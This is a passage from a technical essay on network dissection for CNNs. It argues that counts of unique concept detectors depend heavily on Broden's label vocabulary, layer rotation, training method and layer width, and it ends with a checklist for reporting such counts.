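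Some researchers train networks to raise the count. In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) push groups of filters to be active in the same image regions. Their interpretability score is the sum of the unique detectors in each layer, so a concept with detectors in three layers counts three times. For an AlexNet trained on Places365, the score rose from 130 to 185, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.5%.

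### Ten units for ten dog breeds

Suppose a network has ten units, each active on exactly one dog breed. If the probing images contain ten equally common breeds, each unit has an IoU of 0.10 with "dog".

| Vocabulary and images | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "dog", ten breeds in the images | 10 | 1 |
| ten breed names, ten breeds in the images | 10 | 10 |
| "dog", thirty breeds in the images | 0 | 0 |
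| no word that fits | 0 | 0 |

A second network might have one unit each for beds, lamps, sofas and seven other household objects. Measured with Broden, this network would have ten unique detectors and the dog network would have one, although both have ten units with a clear meaning.

Something similar may have happened when Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and trained it further on ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds. Several units became dog detectors, and the number of unique object detectors slowly fell. Broden's labels can't show whether those units responded to different breeds. If they did, the network gained distinctions even though the count fell.

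### Rotating a layer

Rotating AlexNet's conv5 layer, which replaces its units with random mixtures of them, reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. The words and images stayed the same, so the vocabulary is unlikely to explain the drop. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both.

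The test shows that arbitrary directions in the layer don't match Broden's words as well as units do. The number of chances to match, about 1,200 per unit, can't alone explain the labels, since the mixtures had just as many. A fifth of the count remained for the mixtures, which gives a rough baseline for arbitrary directions. In a layer with 64 unique detectors, that baseline would be about 13.

But we can't learn anything about the unlabeled units from the test. A unit that detects the corners of rooms has no label before the rotation, so the rotation can't remove one.

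The test also doesn't show that single units are the best directions to name. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) searched for better ones in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Their method learns directions from unlabeled images and then names them with network dissection. They compared these directions with the layer's units and with those found by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most.

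| 512 directions in the same layer | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| the layer's own units | 414 | 204 |
| PCA | 180 | 63 |
| learned directions | 407 | 269 |

The learned directions match about a third more concepts than the units do, using the same vocabulary. PCA's count may be low partly because of mask size. An average image patch activates about ten PCA directions but fewer than two units or learned directions, so PCA's masks are much larger and match small concepts poorly.

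Whether the count drops after rotation also depends on the network's design. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The count fell for an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies an activation function to its residual outputs (the sums of each block's result and its input). It stayed level for a ResNet-50 without that activation function and rose for ConvNeXt, which also lacks one there.

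They explain the difference with the activation function. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, one unit at a time, so mixing the units before this step generally can't be undone afterward. Reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number can be undone, but neither mixes them. A ReLU therefore makes the layer depend on its particular units, and without it a concept has less reason to line up with one. The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept, although the modified ResNet-50 still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

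### Networks trained on scenes and on objects

Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places than in networks trained on ImageNet. They suggest that a network that recognizes scenes benefits from detecting many objects, because a scene consists of several of them.

Broden's vocabulary favors networks trained on Places over those trained on ImageNet. About a third of Broden's class entries are scenes, and many of its objects are things found in rooms and streets. ADE20K, which supplies most of these labels, shares some photographs with Places. Much of what an ImageNet network has to learn is too fine for Broden's labels, such as the difference between two breeds of terrier, which Broden covers with a single label.

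Varshneya and colleagues also counted unique detectors in ordinarily trained networks, which gives a layer-by-layer comparison for AlexNet:

| Layer | Trained on Places365 | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 | 5 |
| conv2 | 12 | 20 |
| conv3 | 22 | 34 |
| conv4 | 36 | 28 |
| conv5 | 54 | 49 |
| Sum | 130 | 136 |

Places is clearly ahead only in conv4, and ImageNet has the higher total. The gap is much larger in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, at 119 to 89. Both explanations predict an advantage for Places in late layers, where most object and scene detectors are, so these numbers can't be used to choose between them.

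The gap of five in conv5 is also too small to mean much. In the same experiments, adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised the Places AlexNet's conv5 count from 54 to 59, whereas Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that it lowered the count significantly. A difference in how two groups train a network can evidently reverse a result even when both use the same vocabulary.

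Tests of the features on other tasks give some support to the vocabulary explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each network's last convolutional layer. Features from Places networks did better on two scene datasets, and features from ImageNet networks did better on Caltech-256, an object dataset. For recognizing human actions, Bau and colleagues got the best result from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although a ResNet-152 trained on Places had more unique object detectors. One would expect this result if the ImageNet network makes useful distinctions that Broden has no labels for. Bau and colleagues propose that a network's accuracy also depends on how well its concepts suit the task, which could explain the result even if Broden's labels have no gap.

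I would treat the Places advantage as a finding about how well each network matches Broden. Researchers could test the broader claim by adding breed names and other ImageNet classes to the vocabulary, along with photographs that show them, and counting the labeled units again. If the claim is right, the Places networks should stay ahead.

### Self-supervised networks

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as coloring a grey photograph or solving a jigsaw puzzle made from an image. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 of them, nearly all based on AlexNet. Most had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The researchers concluded that such tasks are much weaker than human labels at producing interpretable concepts.

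Broden's vocabulary could explain part of this. A network that learns to put video frames in order may have units for posture or direction of motion, and Broden has no labels for either. Such units might still overlap with a texture, since even an AlexNet trained for only nine iterations has units that match "chequered". Some units may therefore get a texture label only because Broden lacks the right one.

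The network trained to color photographs is harder to explain this way. It had almost no color detectors, although the same eleven color names matched units in other networks. Its input is grey, so it has no colors to respond to. The classifier tests, which don't use Broden, also support the authors' explanation, because features from the supervised networks did much better than features from the self-supervised ones on all three datasets. But those datasets consist of scenes and objects, so they test the same kinds of category that Broden contains.

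A newer training method reversed the 2017 result. *UniMoCo* compares several ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, with class labels for 0% to 100% of the images. The network trained without labels had more detectors than one trained in the usual way with all the labels. The vocabulary can't have caused the reversal, since both studies used Broden's six categories. The 2017 result therefore applies to the tasks and networks of that time, and self-supervised training doesn't always produce fewer labeled units than supervised training.

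The two counts also diverged in this experiment. As the share of labeled images rose, *UniMoCo*'s detectors increased steadily, but its unique detectors peaked when 10% of images were labeled and showed no clear trend. The paper suggests that units may detect several concepts, of which network dissection counts only the best match. Alternatively, training with class labels may lead a network to separate breeds and other fine categories, which would add detectors without adding unique ones.

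*UniMoCo* proposes the number of detectors as a measure of how well a network transfers to new tasks. The network trained without labels had more detectors than the ordinary supervised network, and it did transfer better to finding objects in PASCAL VOC, with an average precision of 57.4 against 53.5. But a simple classifier on its features recognized only 71.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 76.5% for the supervised network.

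### Widening the last layer

Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units, removed the fully connected layers after it, and trained the network on Places365. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, barely increased the number of unique detectors. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help to recognize scenes.

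The word list could also stop the count from rising, though they don't mention it. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found six units for different types of lamp. If a wider layer adds units for more types, each gets the label "lamp" and the number of unique detectors stays the same.

A simple calculation shows how repetition alone can produce such a plateau. Suppose each of n labeled units gets its label at random from N equally likely words. The expected number of different labels is

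N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

For the conv5 layer with 102 detectors and 64 unique detectors, this gives N ≈ 100. If the same 40% of units get a label at every width, the formula predicts the following:

| Units in the layer | Detectors | Unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 768 | 306 | 95 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 408 | 98 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 816 | 100 | 0.05 |

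The predicted count rises by half when the layer triples in width, then hardly changes as the layer widens further, much as in the experiment. Real labels aren't equally likely, so the true curve should flatten more gradually. The calculation also doesn't explain why only about 100 words are possible labels. Each word has to be in Broden, cover a suitable share of the pixels, and describe something this network responds to.

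VGG-16's last convolutional layer had 119 unique detectors, so Broden had not run out of labels for networks trained on scenes. This suggests a limit in AlexNet, but the extra units may have made finer distinctions than Broden's labels capture. The total number of detectors at 1,024 and 2,048 units would help, but Bau and colleagues report only the unique count for those widths. If the total kept rising and people could tell apart units with the same label, Broden's vocabulary would be at least part of the limit.

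Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unique detectors might favor large networks. They also divide this count by the number of units, which changes the ranking. ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG has the most per unit. The ratio favors small networks, as the last column of the table shows, so a comparison of layers with different widths needs both numbers.

### Comparisons with other vocabularies

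The later experiments on batch normalization, self-supervision and rotation all used Broden, so they tested the 2017 results on new networks with the same vocabulary. About half of the units labeled with both ADE20K and Pascal photographs got very different names from the two sets, so some rankings might change with a new vocabulary.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a different vocabulary from Broden's. It labels neurons by how closely they match written concepts, drops neurons that score below a minimum, and compares the share of neurons in each category across models. It also calls this grouping network dissection, although the scores don't come from masks or IoU, so readers can't tell from the name alone how a count was obtained. In a ResNet-50, the labels revealed a cluster of neurons for Chinese text, a kind of concept that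 Broden has no category for. The comparison doesn't revisit the ranking of Places above ImageNet.

La Rosa and Gilpin labeled units in two scene networks, an AlexNet and a DenseNet-161 trained on Places365, using both human masks and masks from segmentation models. They report the average overlap between units and formulas, not the number of units above a cutoff, so their results don't show whether ranking the networks by number of detectors would give the same order with both kinds of masks.

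Doumanoglou and colleagues check one ranking without using concept labels. For each direction, they take 100 images in which it is most clearly active, crop them to the active region, and use CLIP to measure how far apart the crops are. In the ResNet-18, the average distance was 7.50 for PCA, 7.02 for units and 6.73 for learned directions, where lower means more alike. Counting unique detectors gives the same order. The crops still come from the probing images, so the result depends on those images.

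### Broden in papers from 2025 and 2026

Doumanoglou and colleagues use Broden to label directions in five networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They call the labeling a best-effort approach because limits in the annotations may disadvantage directions learned without labels.

They also avoid the 0.04 cutoff by averaging the counts over every cutoff from 0 to 1. For detectors, the average is the sum of all the best IoU scores. For unique detectors, it is the sum of each matched concept's highest score. In the ResNet-18, the units have slightly more detectors than the learned directions when the cutoff is used (414 to 407), but the learned directions are well ahead without it (50.3 to 34.6) because many of their scores are far above 0.04.

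The two sums can also give opposite rankings. In EfficientNet, PCA directions have a higher sum for detectors than the units do (48.0 against 35.9) but a lower sum for unique detectors (3.1 against 7.1), because many of the directions match the same few concepts.

Other recent papers use Broden without counting detectors. *CE-FAM* (2025) tests how well a method locates concepts in images, and adjusts the scores for region size to make large and small concepts easier to compare. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* runs its resampling test on a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Network dissection needs an activation map, which a transformer doesn't have, so the researchers arranged the transformer's values for image patches into a grid. *Hide and Seek* uses the repackaged version of Broden and lists the concepts whose annotations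 were wrong.

### What to report with a count

A reader can judge a count only if the report includes the following:

1. The version of the dataset. Say whether it is the original Broden or a repackaged one, and give the image size and the software used.
2. The word list. Publish the words in each category and any that were added or removed. Say whether a word in two categories, such as "skyscraper", counts twice.
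3. The images. Name the source collections, and give the number of photographs from each.
4. The thresholds. Give both the share of activations that counts as strong and the IoU cutoff. For a comparison, repeat the count at a few other cutoffs.
5. The share of unlabeled units, next to the number of detectors, unique detectors and units in the layer. For the conv5 layer above, these are 60%, 102, 64 and 256. If the comparison is between training methods, include several training runs of each.
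6. A hand check of some unlabeled units. Choose them at random and have at least two people describe each one without seeing its best match. If people can name half of a sample of 40 from the 154 unlabeled units in that conv5 layer, the share for all 154 is probably between 37% and 63%.
7. The result with a second vocabulary, using the same images and thresholds where possible. If no second vocabulary is available, delete a random half of Broden's words, count again, and repeat this many times. A ranking that often changes depends on the word list. One that never changes could still be wrong about concepts that Broden lacks altogether, since deleting words can't reveal what a missing word would have matched.
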